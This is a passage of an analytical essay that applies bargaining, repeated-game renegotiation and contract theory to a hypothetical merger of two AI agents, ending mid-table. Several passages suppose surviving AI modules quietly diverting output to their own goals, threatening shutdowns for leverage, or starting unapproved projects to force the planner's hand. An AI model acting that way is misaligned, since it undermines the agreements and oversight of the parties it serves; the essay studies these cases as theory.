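Based on the table, the safest rule seems to be to let the current deal continue until everybody agrees to change it. Legislatures often work this way, since an existing law usually stands until a new one passes. Economists call this bargaining with an endogenous status quo, because each agreement becomes the default for the next round. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zapal, 2022) surveys the theory, which supports the rule only under certain conditions.

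One condition is that every part has a veto. Kalandrakis (2001), in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, studies three legislators who divide a new dollar in every period. A randomly chosen legislator proposes a division, which needs two votes to pass. If the proposal fails, the previous period's division applies again.

Suppose the last division was 60 cents, 40 cents and nothing. The member with 60 cents proposes to take the whole dollar. The member with nothing will get nothing whether or not the proposal passes, and so is willing to vote for it. Two members now have nothing under the default, so whoever proposes next can take the whole dollar with the vote of a member who has nothing. In the equilibrium Kalandrakis describes, every later proposer does the same. This pattern starts after at most two and a half periods on average, however equal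 the initial division was.

Larger groups do no better. *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* (Kalandrakis, 2007) finds an equilibrium for five or more members in which the proposer takes everything from the third period on. If one member makes all the proposals, that member takes everything from the second period on. So if a merged agent has several surviving parts that decide by majority vote, the part that drafts the plans might be able to overturn the original compromise without threatening anyone.

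Giving one part a veto does not solve the problem, because the veto protects only that part. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, finds that if one member can block every change, that member's share eventually comes arbitrarily close to the whole, whatever the initial division. This takes longer when members are more patient, but it still happens.

Extreme outcomes are not inevitable without a veto. Kalandrakis notes that the equilibrium for larger groups no longer holds if each extra cent is worth much less to a member than the one before. Baron and Bowen (2013), in *Dynamic Coalitions*, describe other equilibria of a similar game, in which a coalition forms behind one policy and stays together. The outcome also depends on what is being voted on. David Baron showed in 1996 that if legislators choose a single number, such as the size of one programme, their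 decisions drift towards the median member's preference. The surviving parts of a merged agent might therefore settle in the middle when they vote on how cautious it should be, but go to extremes when they vote on shares of its resources.

When a merged agent has two parts and each has a veto, the main danger is that the deal becomes too hard to change. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) models two parties that must both approve spending on a public good, with a randomly chosen party making each proposal. If spending lapses to zero without a new agreement, the amount varies with who makes the proposal. If the old amount stays in force, the parties can get stuck with it after conditions change.

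They may also refuse a change that would suit both of them now, because it would weaken their position later. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, find that when preferences shift over time, parties disagree more often under this rule than under a default fixed from outside, and that negotiations can reach complete gridlock.

Bowen and colleagues show that a more detailed default can avoid both problems. The first proposer writes a rule that sets an amount for every set of conditions that might arise. It can choose the rule so that no later proposer could find a change that is better for itself and acceptable to the other party. Canada similarly links the maximum length of unemployment benefits to the local unemployment rate. For A and B, the default could say how to divide the resources for each possible result of an ore survey. The method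 works only for conditions that the parties can write into the rule and check later. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the mood of the electorate, for example, may not qualify.

A veto may still not protect A if B's part can lock itself into a demand. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies two players who divide a fresh supply of some good in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand for half or more:

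- If both stay flexible, the last division applies again.
- If only one commits, it gets what it demands, and the other takes the rest.
- If both commit to demands that add up to more than the whole, they destroy that period's supply.

The players in this game have diminishing returns, as A and B do. Pei proves that if they are patient enough and lose little enough by committing, there are equilibria in which both demand exactly half in almost every period, whatever division they started from. In such an equilibrium, starting at 76:24 would do little for A in the long run. Other equilibria exist, so the result shows only that this could happen to the deal. The first row of the table therefore depends on the assumption that the parts cannot make binding demands that override the default.

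It is unclear whether advanced AIs would find it easier to enforce a default or to overturn one. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would let A and B write a default that no part could disrupt. But the same ability to make binding commitments could help a surviving part make a credible threat. The default should hold if A and B fix it before they hand over their resources and the merged agent can prevent its parts from binding themselves to anything new, but it might not if the parts can still make binding commitments later.

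### Is it still a merger if the parts can bargain?

Somebody might object that if A's and B's old goals survive in parts that can hold out for better terms, A and B have formed an alliance with shared equipment rather than merged. Dai proposed one AI with one goal, which was appealing because it would save the resources spent on bargaining and enforcement. Parts that keep bargaining would still use those resources.

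The objection is fair as a point about words, but the problem remains. An alliance whose members have given up their separate factories has a new fallback, and the calculation above applies to it unchanged. Whether a part can reopen the deal depends on whether it can refuse to cooperate and what would happen if it did. If the merged agent could replace the part within minutes and lose nothing, the merger is a full fusion for this purpose. If a refusal would halt production for a year, the fusion is only partial, even if the designers intended a full one.

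There is also a practical reason to expect partial fusions. Large software systems are made of modules, and keeping a working module usually takes less work than building a new one. B may have spent years training a system to run thumbtack factories, and the merged agent could save a lot of work by keeping it. If the training also gave that system B's goal, the merged agent would inherit the goal too. People might not notice for a long time, because a module with the goal of making more thumbtacks would behave like one that is only good at making them until somebody proposed making fewer.

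This makes partial fusion likely for mergers that reuse old parts, but reused modules are not enough on their own to cause trouble. Most modules control something but have no preference about how the merged agent divides its resources. A furnace's temperature controller, for example, could seriously disrupt production but has no goal that this would serve. The risk comes from modules that can plan, know about the deal and prefer one side of it. Builders could replace those few and keep the rest. Building the merged agent from scratch, as Dai proposed, would avoid inheriting any of them, but A and B would lose whatever their old systems had learned.

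## What makes an equilibrium renegotiation-proof, and does the idea apply after a merger?

The bargains described so far happened once. Parties that merge in stages, and parts that survive a merger, deal with each other many times, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. Economists model such dealings as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice over and over. The threat of later punishment can keep players to an agreement even if no court enforces it. But carrying out a threat often hurts the side that made it, and after somebody cheats, both sides may prefer to drop the threat and carry on as before. An equilibrium is renegotiation-proof if the players would never jointly agree to abandon it, whatever has happened.

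### Cooperation under threat

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both defect and get nothing.

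Now suppose they play for ever with a discount factor of 0.9, so that a payoff in the next period counts nine tenths as much as the same payoff today. It is convenient to scale the total so that getting 2 in every period is worth 2. The value of the game to a player is then

0.1 × (this period's payoff) + 0.9 × (the value of everything afterwards)

Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then both defect forever. A cheater gets 3 once and nothing later, which is worth 0.3, while cooperating is worth 2. The threat is also credible in one sense, because a player whose opponent will always defect can't do better than defecting too. The equilibrium is therefore subgame-perfect, which means that no player, acting alone, could gain by departing from its strategy at any point in the game, including after somebody has cheated.

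### The temptation to forgive

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that players who can talk would carry out such a threat. After a defection, the threat would leave both players with a payoff of zero in every later round. Either could propose to overlook the defection and go back to cooperating, and both would gain. If they believed cooperation was possible before the defection, one act of cheating gives them no reason to stop believing it.

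But a player who expects forgiveness should cheat, because it gets 3 now and 2 in every later period, which is worth 2.1. So the cooperation that made forgiveness attractive would never have started.

Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuation equilibria is strictly better for both players than another. A continuation equilibrium is how the players would continue from some point in the game, given what they have done so far. Bernheim and Ray independently published the same definition in 1989. Punishment is still possible because the continuation can depend on the history of the game, but no punishment can leave both players strictly worse off than another continuation of the same equilibrium would.

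The table compares four ways to respond after player 1 cheats. A response has to make cheating worth less than 2, and it must not leave both players with less than the 2 they would each get by forgiving.

| Response to player 1's cheating | Value from then on | What cheating is worth to player 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgive at once | (2, 2) | 2.1 | Cheating pays |
| Both defect for ever | (0, 0) | 0.3 | Both would rather forgive |
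| Both defect for one period, then cooperate | (1.8, 1.8) | 1.92 | Both would rather forgive |
| Player 1 cooperates for one period while player 2 defects, then both cooperate | (1.7, 2.1) | 1.83 | Passes |

The third response is much milder than the second but fails for the same reason. In the fourth, player 1 does penance by taking −1 for one period and then gets 2 for ever, which is worth 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7. Player 2 gets 3 for one period and then 2 for ever, which is worth 2.1. Player 1 would prefer to skip the penance, but player 2 would lose by agreeing.

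Player 1 must also be willing to do its penance. If it defects instead, it gets 0 for that period and has to start the penance again, which is worth 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, less than the 1.7 it gets by complying. Player 2 has no reason to waive the penance, since it gets a payoff of 3 by defecting.

With these payoffs, both penance and the threat of permanent defection deter cheating if the discount factor is at least one third. Eric van Damme proved that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation-proof threats can always sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough for any threats to sustain it. Farrell and Maskin point out that this is unusual. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can hold its opponent down to the payoff the opponent can guarantee itself, while still doing very well.

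### Which agreements pass the weak test

Farrell and Maskin's first theorem extends the idea of penance to other two-player games. Take a pair of average payoffs (v₁, v₂) that the players would like to sustain, with each player getting more than it could guarantee itself. Patient players can sustain it in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if, for each player i, the game has a pair of actions with two properties:

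- Player i, even if it makes its best response to the other's action, gets less than vᵢ.
- The other player, j, gets at least vⱼ while the punishment lasts.

The first property ensures that the punishment leaves player i worse off, and the second ensures that the punisher has no reason to call it off. After player i cheats, the players use this pair of actions for a few periods and then return to normal. The conditions are also necessary if "less than vᵢ" is weakened to "no more than vᵢ".

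Farrell and Maskin's original proof contained a mistake. Some payoff pairs are averages that players can reach only by moving between different actions, and they must do so without ever passing through a continuation that is worse for both. The proof assumed that players could reach a payoff by randomising separately, when sometimes they can reach it only by coordinating, say by watching the same coin. Günther (2017) gave a counterexample to this step in *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, but thought at first that the original conditions were still sufficient. The published correction, which has the same title (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon 2019), proved the result under slightly more demanding conditions. The mistake doesn't affect the penance example, because the players reach (2, 2) simply by cooperating.

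The conditions can rule out very unequal deals. Farrell and Maskin analyze two models of a market in which two firms want to share the monopoly profit. If the firms choose how much to produce, each must get more than a ninth of the profit. If they choose prices, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper, each must get almost a third. A 76:24 split, like the one between A and B, would be allowed in the first market but not the second, though this is only an illustration because A and B are not selling anything. The price-setting case is stricter because a firm can punish its rival only by keeping its own price too low to be worth undercutting, which reduces the punisher's profit.

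In the worst case, the possibility of renegotiation destroys all cooperation. Farrell and Maskin found this in a version of stone-scissors-paper in which both players get nothing if they make the same choice. Any action that keeps one player's payoff low also keeps the other's low, so punishing one player always gives the other a reason to forgive. However, Evans and Maskin (1989) showed in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that in almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium on the Pareto frontier. In the exceptions, tiny changes to the payoffs are enough to restore one.

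### A stronger test, which sometimes nothing passes

The weak test compares an agreement's possible continuations only with each other. Defecting forever from the first period passes because every continuation is the same. Yet two players in that equilibrium would surely notice that they could both do better by adopting the penance agreement.

Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. The penance agreement qualifies because its values of (2, 2), (1.7, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.7) all lie on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative is better for both players. In the market where firms choose quantities, the strong test requires each firm to get more than a quarter of the profit, so a 76:24 split narrowly fails.

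In the price-setting market, no equilibrium passes the strong test when the firms are very patient. The punishments there require a firm to choose its price at random, which wastes profit, so during a punishment both firms would gain by switching to another weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. That agreement needs punishments too, and at some point in it both firms would again gain by switching.

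One remedy is to let the players pay fines. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, give each player an income in every period that is more than three times the largest payoff in the underlying game. They prove that a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium then exists if the players are patient enough, and that all such equilibria are close to efficient. A fine is a good punishment because the other side gains what the cheater loses. But when the players are patient enough, any efficient division that gives both more than they could guarantee themselves passes the strong test, so A and B could not use it to decide whether A should get 76% or 50%.

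The strong test may also be too strict, as Farrell and Maskin concede. An agreement fails it whenever a better weakly renegotiation-proof one exists, even if players would then abandon that one for a third. Players who know the better agreement won't last might sensibly keep the one they have.

### What happens when somebody says no

Both tests assume that two players will switch to another continuation if they could gain by it, but leave out how one player makes the offer and the other answers. Two later theories include this exchange, and under them players can use some of the threats that Farrell and Maskin reject.

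In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson start every period with negotiations in which the players can pay each other. If the talks fail, no money changes hands and the players follow a plan for disagreement, which may be bad for both, until they negotiate again in the next period. Miller and Watson compare this to a strike or a lockout. In equilibrium the talks always succeed, but the disagreement plan still affects the outcome, because the players divide what they gain over disagreement according to their bargaining power.

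Applied to the prisoner's dilemma above, with equal bargaining power, their method lets the players sustain any division of the total of 4 between (3, 1) and (1, 3). Take the division that most favours player 1:

1. If talks fail, player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates for one period, which pays 3 and −1.
2. If player 2 does its part, the next period starts from about (2.89, 1.11). If it refuses, the next period starts from (3, 1), which makes refusal pointless.
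3. Disagreement is therefore worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2.89 = 2.9 to player 1 and 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1.11 = 0.9 to player 2.
4. Agreement is worth 4 in total and disagreement 3.8. Splitting the difference equally gives (3, 1).

A player who cheats can therefore end up at the low end of this range, with 1 instead of 2, while the pair still gets the full 4. The threat of a bad period affects the terms even though the bad period never happens. Miller and Watson prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists for every discount factor below 1 in any finite two-player game, and that all such equilibria of a given game have the same joint payoff. That payoff can depend heavily on who has the bargaining power.

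Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, go further and allow punishments that stay bad for both sides. In their model, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan at the end of each period, and the other can accept or refuse. Suppose a punishment phase is worth (0.5, 0.5) and player 1 proposes going back to (2, 2). Player 2 would normally accept. But if both players understand that a refusal will lead to an equilibrium worth 0.1 to player 1 and 2.5 to player 2, player 2 would refuse, and player 1, expecting this, would never make the offer. Safronov and Strulovici compare the offer to a bribe, since a society may reward someone who turns down a bribe and exposes it.

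They do require the players to carry out any equilibrium plan that one proposes and the other accepts, so the players can't treat every proposal as empty talk. If the players are patient and can make proposals often, each must then get at least the larger of two amounts: what it can guarantee itself, and what it would get under the other player's favourite outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma these are 0 and −1, so the minimum is no higher than what each player can guarantee itself. The minimum has an effect when the players want similar things. If both have the same favourite outcome, only that outcome survives.

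Another reason to refuse an offer of forgiveness is that the cheater may cheat again. *Reneging and Renegotiation* presents a model in which players distrust the promises of somebody who has already broken one. The model permits much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach in some games, but rules out efficient equilibria in others.

Of these theories, Safronov and Strulovici's depends most on shared expectations. Both players have to know what follows each refusal and believe that the reward will arrive. Two AIs could in principle write all of this into their agreement, but AIs that had merely drifted into a dispute probably couldn't rely on it.

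### An experiment in forgiveness

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested whether people forgive cheats and whether forgiveness destroys cooperation. They recruited 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University to play a two-period pricing game up to 20 times, with a new partner each time.

In the first period, two players each got 60 points if both chose a high price, but a player who undercut a high price with a medium one got 114. In the second period, each got 120 if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low, and neither could gain by undercutting. A player could therefore threaten to choose low in the second period if the other cheated in the first. Cheating would then bring 114 + 30 = 144 points, less than the 60 + 120 = 180 from cooperating. But if the players forgave the cheating and both chose high,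 the cheater would get 114 + 120 = 234. Renegotiation theory therefore predicts that letting players talk between the periods should prevent cooperation in the first.

All subjects played the first ten games without any communication, and by the tenth only 4 percent chose the high price in the first period. The rules then differed between groups:

- One group still could not communicate, and cooperation stayed near zero.
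- Two groups could choose messages from a fixed menu before the game. Cooperation rose and then collapsed, even in the group whose menu included threats. Nine tenths of the explicit threats in that group were to choose the medium price, which was too mild to deter anybody.
- A group that could chat freely before the game also slipped at first, but recovered. In the last game, 72 percent of its members chose the high price.
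- The last group could chat freely both before the game and between the two periods. It cooperated most of all, and its cooperation never declined.

The last result is the opposite of what the theory predicts, even though players did forgive cheating, largely in line with the theory. When one player cheated in the last group, somebody proposed in 89 percent of cases that both choose the high price anyway, and 64 percent of those pairs did so. Of the players whose partner had cheated, 65 percent still chose the high price in the second period, compared with 45 percent in the group that could chat only beforehand. Cheating remained profitable on average.

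Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the second chat also let people tell each other off. Among players whose partner cheated them, 73 percent did so. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." The prospect of such a message may have been punishment enough for many people, and sending one barely hurt the sender.

The evidence for this is indirect. Of the 76 people in the last group, 56 never received a reprimand, and they broke only 2 percent of their agreements to choose the high price. But reprimands went to cheats, so these 56 were bound to be mostly honest. The other 20 broke 49 percent of their agreements, and that rate did not fall after a reprimand. A follow-up experiment gives better support. Its players could renegotiate only by choosing from a menu, so they could not insult each other, and adding renegotiation made no real difference to cooperation. In a similar menu-based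 experiment by Andersson and Wengström, renegotiation reduced cooperation, as the theory predicts.

The menu experiments may be the closer comparison for AI agents. A planning module that exchanges offers with another module, and has no feelings about being called a cheat, resembles the 20 people whom scolding did not change. If the comparison holds, the standard theory might describe such modules better than it described the students, though Cooper and Kühn did not test AI agents.

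### Before the merger is complete

Until A and B have finished merging, they are two players who can punish and forgive, so the theory applies. Suppose they transfer their resources in stages, and each has threatened a ruinous war if the other holds anything back. Halfway through, A withholds a shipment. A war would leave both with almost nothing, while resuming the merger would give them the agreed utilities of 0.873 and 0.488. Both would rather resume, so the threat fails even the weak test. A can work this out in advance, so the threat doesn't limit how much it withholds.

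The threat that won A its 76% has the same weakness, unless A is bound to carry it out, as Nash assumed. If the two could keep talking until the moment A attacked, they would have good reason to sign a deal first. Miller and Watson's approach would still allow A to do some damage for one round before talks resumed.

A penalty that moves resources from one goal to the other works better. The agreement could say that if A withholds a shipment, its share of the merged resources falls from 76% to 70%. A's utility would drop to 0.837 and B's would rise to 0.548. B would not want to waive the penalty, just as player 2 did not want to cancel player 1's penance. A would accept the penalty as long as the reduced share was better for it than fighting. If fighting gave A a utility of 0.6, its share could fall as low as 36% before it preferred to fight. As A hands over more of its resources, fighting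 becomes less attractive to it, and B can insist on larger penalties.

A staged merger differs from the infinitely repeated games above because it has a last stage. Ray's lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006), show how a known end date can make cooperation rise and fall. In Ray's example, a lender gets a borrower to repay by threatening to finance only the less profitable of two projects after a default. The lender earns the same interest on both projects, so it gains nothing by forgiving a default. Each extra period gives the borrower more to lose, which allows a larger loan. But the worse project can use only a limited amount of money. Once loans exceed that limit, the lender would also lose from the punishment, and both sides would prefer forgiveness. The threat is then no longer credible, so in a game one period longer the first loan has to drop back to the size that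 the borrower would repay without any threat.

The last transfer is the risky one for A and B, because there is no later transfer whose terms could be changed to punish a party for withholding it. The merged agent would have to impose the penalty itself by adjusting the compromise weights, and the parties would have to trust it to do so after they were gone. Whether they could rely on that penalty is a question about contracts, which have their own theory of renegotiation.

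### After the merger is complete

After a full fusion, the merged agent is the only player, so any subgame-perfect plan it follows is automatically renegotiation-proof. With one player, subgame perfection already requires the best available plan after every history, so the agent has no better continuation to switch to.

Passing the test is no evidence that the compromise is stable. An agent with weights of 0.64 and 0.36 passes, and so does one with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. If a programming error turned the first agent into the second, the new agent would still pass, even though A's and B's original bargain would be lost. The test rules out a joint decision by several parties to change course, but it doesn't rule out a single agent losing the goal it started with.

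In a partial fusion, the parts that kept the old goals are players again. Suppose A's part and B's part each run some of the machinery. Each can follow the common plan or quietly divert output to its own goal, with payoffs like those in the prisoner's dilemma. They could deter each other from cheating through penance, in which a part that diverted output would have to follow the plan for a while as the other diverted some of its own output. Software parts might deal with each other thousands of times an hour, which would put the discount factor between rounds very close to 1 and make even short-lived penalties effective. They would have to detect the cheating, though, and the standard model assumes that each player sees what the other has done.

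If one part threatened to shut everything down, the threat would fail the weak test, as the threat of a ruinous war does, because both parts would agree to call the shutdown off. But under Miller and Watson's theory, if the parts negotiate afresh in every round and a failed round would bring a brief stoppage that hurts A's goal more than B's, the prospect of that stoppage shifts the terms in B's favour, even though it never happens.

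With three or more surviving parts, the theory becomes much less reliable. Farrell and Maskin's results extend easily to larger groups mathematically, but they doubted that their definitions were right for those groups. Two parts could renegotiate between themselves and leave out the third, much as two of the three legislators in the earlier voting game could take everything from the other one. Such a deal might undo an agreement even if the parts would never all agree to replace it.

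## Do contracts built to survive renegotiation carry over to a merged agent?

A and B could write penalties into the merger agreement to protect their 76:24 deal, but two parties can usually agree to replace a contract they have signed, and courts rarely stop them. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who in 1919 voided a contract's ban on later changes: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other."

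Economists have therefore looked for contracts that the parties are free to change but will never both want to change. Renegotiation-proof equilibria are based on the same idea, but a contract has written terms that someone enforces.

### Writing the later deal into the first one

If two parties sign a contract knowing that they will later replace it with different terms, they could get the same outcome by signing the later terms at the start. Economists call this the renegotiation-proofness principle. Parties can use a contract that they will never renegotiate to achieve anything they could achieve by signing a contract and then renegotiating it.

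*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1988) rules out a second renegotiation when an employer makes all the offers to a worker. If the employer could improve on the second contract with a third, it would have proposed the third when it replaced the first.

Renegotiation can still do harm under this principle. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, point out that if a contract can cover everything the parties can observe, the freedom to renegotiate can only hurt them. Any benefit of renegotiation could have been written into the original contract, and some useful contracts stop working because the parties will not stick to them.

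Their simplest example is a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, and everybody would be happy to cancel the test. But if the pupils expect her to cancel it, they won't study.

### What the freedom to renegotiate costs

Fudenberg and Tirole studied the same problem in employment contracts. Suppose a firm hires a manager for a project that has an 80% chance of succeeding if the manager works hard and a 40% chance otherwise. The firm can't see how hard the manager works. The manager's utility is the square root of their pay in thousands of pounds, minus 4 if they work hard. Another job would give them a utility of 10.

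The cheapest contract that makes hard work worthwhile pays £256,000 for success and £36,000 for failure. Working hard then gives the manager 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 6 − 4 = 10, and slacking gives 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 6 = 10, so the manager is just willing to work hard. The firm pays £212,000 on average.

Suppose the manager has done the work, but nobody knows yet whether the project has succeeded. A sure salary of £196,000 is worth 14 to the manager, the same as the gamble on success. The firm could offer slightly more, the manager would accept, and the firm would save almost £16,000. But a manager who expects this offer has no reason to work hard, because the salary will be the same with or without the effort.

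Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) show that the firm therefore can't be certain of getting hard work. In equilibrium the manager sometimes slacks, and the contract offers a choice between a safe salary (£100,000 in this example) and the risky pay. The firm no longer knows whether the manager it would be insuring worked hard or slacked. If it made the risky option safer, a manager who had slacked would want that option too, so the firm would also have to raise the safe salary. In the example, this extra cost stops the firm from renegotiating only if the manager slacks at least two times in seven. Overpaying the manager would lower that minimum, and they find that this can be worth the money for some attitudes to risk.

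The result depends on who proposes the new terms. Wickelgren (2003) notes in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* that two later papers, by Ma and by Matthews, found no such loss when the worker proposes them.

A merger could run into this problem if one party has work to do first. Suppose A builds factories for the merged agent, and B wants them built carefully. They agree that A's goal will get 90% of the resources if the factories pass an inspection and 20% if they fail. With careful work the factories pass 80% of the time, so A's share averages 76%. Once A has built them, both sides would rather have a fixed 76:24 split than wait for the inspection. With square-root utilities, A's expected utility would rise from 0.85 to 0.87 and B's from 0.43 to 0.49. Because A can foresee this renegotiation, it might build carelessly.

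In a full fusion, the outcome depends on where A and B put the inspection clause. If the merged agent has fixed weights of 0.64 and 0.36 and the clause is only a recorded promise, the agent will ignore it without asking anyone, because a fixed split gives a higher weighted sum.

A and B could instead set the weights at 0.75 and 0.25 if the factories pass inspection, and at one third and two thirds if they fail. The merged agent then has no reason to drop the clause. This works better than an ordinary contract because A and B no longer exist as separate parties who could agree to amend it. It works only if A and B fix the clause before A starts building and can no longer change it by the time A finishes.

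### Deals that come apart as the parties learn

The information a contract reveals can also lead the parties to renegotiate it. Dewatripont (1989), in *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time*, analyses labour contracts in which only the firm knows how profitable it is, and Dewatripont and Maskin give a simpler version with an insurer.

A firm buys insurance against bad times, but the insurer can see only how many people the firm employs. The best contract makes the firm cut more jobs in bad times than it otherwise would, because a firm that was doing well would not cut so many just to collect the insurance. Once the firm has made its cuts in the first year, the insurer knows that times are bad, and both would gain by reversing the extra cuts in the second year. If firms expect this, they have less to lose by claiming, and firms that are doing well may start to claim.

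The parties can adapt by letting the information out more slowly, so that the insurer is still unsure after the first year. Dewatripont and Maskin also find that making the first decision irreversible can help, as can not installing the monitoring system that would reveal the information.

The surviving parts of a merged agent could face the same trade-off. B's part might try to prove that its factories are struggling by shutting down half the production lines. If the lines can restart the next day, the shutdown wastes little, so a part whose factories are doing well could do the same. If restarting takes a year, the shutdown is more convincing but wastes more.

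Pooling resources creates a related difficulty. In another of Dewatripont and Maskin's models, a bad project needs a dollar in each of two periods and then returns between one and two dollars. Nobody would fund it from the start, but once the first dollar is gone, the second is a good investment. A lender with plenty of money will therefore rescue bad projects, and entrepreneurs who know this will apply with them. A lender without money for a second loan can be firmer, because other lenders know less about the project and are less likely to step in. (Splitting credit up in this way has its own cost, since it also discourages good projects that take a long time to pay off.)

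A merged agent that holds all the resources is like the lender with plenty of money. B's part could start building a thumbtack plant that nobody would have approved, and the central planner might then find that finishing it is the best option. This would advance B's goal without anybody making a threat or reopening the agreement.

### A contract that penalises the proposal

Attar and colleagues show how to remove the cost that Fudenberg and Tirole found. Their contract gives the worker a private coin toss whenever the firm proposes new terms. The toss changes what the worker would get under the original contract, and only the worker sees the result before answering the firm.

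In the example of the manager, heads could lower the original pay to £144,000 for success and £4,000 for failure, and tails could raise it to £400,000 and £100,000. Suppose the firm offers the sure salary of £196,000:

- After heads, the manager accepts, because the original contract is now worth less than the offer.
- After tails, the manager refuses and keeps the improved contract, which costs the firm £340,000 on average.

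The firm therefore expects to pay £268,000, compared with £212,000 if it had proposed nothing. No other offer would do better than leaving the contract alone. So the firm never proposes a change, the manager never needs the coin toss, and the manager is again better off working hard.

Attar and colleagues wrote a working version as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its own terms. The idea looks well suited to AIs, but it works only if the manager can refuse the firm's offer, the original contract stays in force unless both agree to replace it, and a court can check the final payment. The manager's message must also stay secret until the firm has made its offer. Two companies can ensure this with encryption, but two parts of one agent might be able to read each other's memory. After a full fusion, there are no separate parties left to make the offer or toss the coin.

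### Investments that only one partner wants

Contracts also have to deal with parties who become dependent on each other. Suppose a seller can spend £50 making a good that is worth £80 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. Making it would create a gain of £30. But if they negotiate the price after the seller has spent the £50, an equal split of the £80 gives the seller £40. The seller would lose £10, so it doesn't make the good. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

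The economist Oliver Williamson called the change that makes hold-up possible the "fundamental transformation". Before the investment, the buyer and seller may each have many possible trading partners. Afterwards they are tied to each other, because the investment is worth much less anywhere else.

The seller in an ordinary contract loses £50 but still has its workshop, while A may hand over everything it could have used to survive alone. A therefore has to consider how the terms might change after the merger. Fighting would give it a utility of 0.6. If surviving parts reopened the deal, and a deadlock would stop everything, the share of resources going to A's goal would fall to half. That is worth 0.71 to A, so it should still merge. But if B's part could run 36% of the resources by itself while A's part could do nothing, A's goal would end up with 24%, worth only 0.49. A would then rather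 fight, even though fighting would leave B with nothing and the merger could have made both better off.

Companies often solve hold-up by merging, since a buyer that owns its supplier has no need to haggle with it. Fully fusing the agents works for the same reason, so A's fear of being squeezed later is a good argument for insisting on full fusion. In a partial fusion, the haggling can continue inside the merged agent, as it can between rival departments in a company.

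### Choosing where the next negotiation starts

The buyer and seller can also solve their problem with a contract. Suppose they agree beforehand on a price of £60, which a court will enforce. The seller makes a profit of £10 and the buyer gains £20. If the buyer later demands a price of £40, the seller can refuse and insist on £60. Any enforceable price between £50 and £80 would make the investment worthwhile.

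The price still matters if they later find a reason to change the contract, because it sets the point they renegotiate from. Say a new design would make the good worth £90 to the buyer at no extra cost. The original contract gives the seller £60 and the buyer a surplus of £20, so splitting the extra £10 equally raises these to £65 and £25. Without the contract, they would split the whole £90 equally and the seller would get £45.

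How well such contracts work depends on what a court can enforce. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore concluded that the parties' freedom to replace a contract at any time severely limits how it can steer later changes. In their model, a court can see whether trade took place but not who prevented it. If the contract price were £60 and the good turned out to be worth only £45 to the buyer, the buyer could refuse to pay £60 and force a lower price. A fixed price therefore protects the seller only as long as the buyer would rather pay it than go without the good.

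Contracts can achieve more when enforcement is stronger. In *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Dewatripont, Rey and Aghion, 1994), the contract sets both the default if talks break down and who has the bargaining power in those talks. Suppose both parties can invest in making the trade more valuable. The party with all the bargaining power collects whatever its own investment adds, so it invests the right amount. The other party receives only what the default gives it, so the contract must set a default that rewards its investment too.

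Courts can secure the default by ordering a party to deliver what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. The bargaining power can come from a penalty for delay. For example, one party might hand over a deposit and get it back without interest when the talks end. Each day of talks then costs that party money, so the other party is under less pressure to settle.

Eric Maskin and John Moore took a more general approach in 1999. They assumed that the parties will renegotiate any wasteful outcome into an efficient one, and that everybody can predict which outcome that will be. The designer of a contract then has to judge each clause by the outcome the parties would reach after renegotiating. A clause that looks harsh may be harmless if the parties will always bargain their way out of it, although it still affects how much each party gets.

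This approach applies directly to a partial fusion. The surviving parts would renegotiate from the new fallback, so choosing one that leaves A's share at 76% is an example of this approach. A and B could also set a penalty for each day of deadlock, to be borne by whichever part had asked to reopen the deal. This would give the parts less reason to ask, but it would also discourage useful proposals, such as swapping two moons when each moon's ore suits the other part's products.

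### What the contracts need, and what a merger leaves

These designs need parties who can accept or refuse a change, an enforceable default, and an enforcer who is not one of the parties. The table shows what remains of each after a merger.

| What the contract needs | After a full fusion | After a partial fusion |
|---|---|---|
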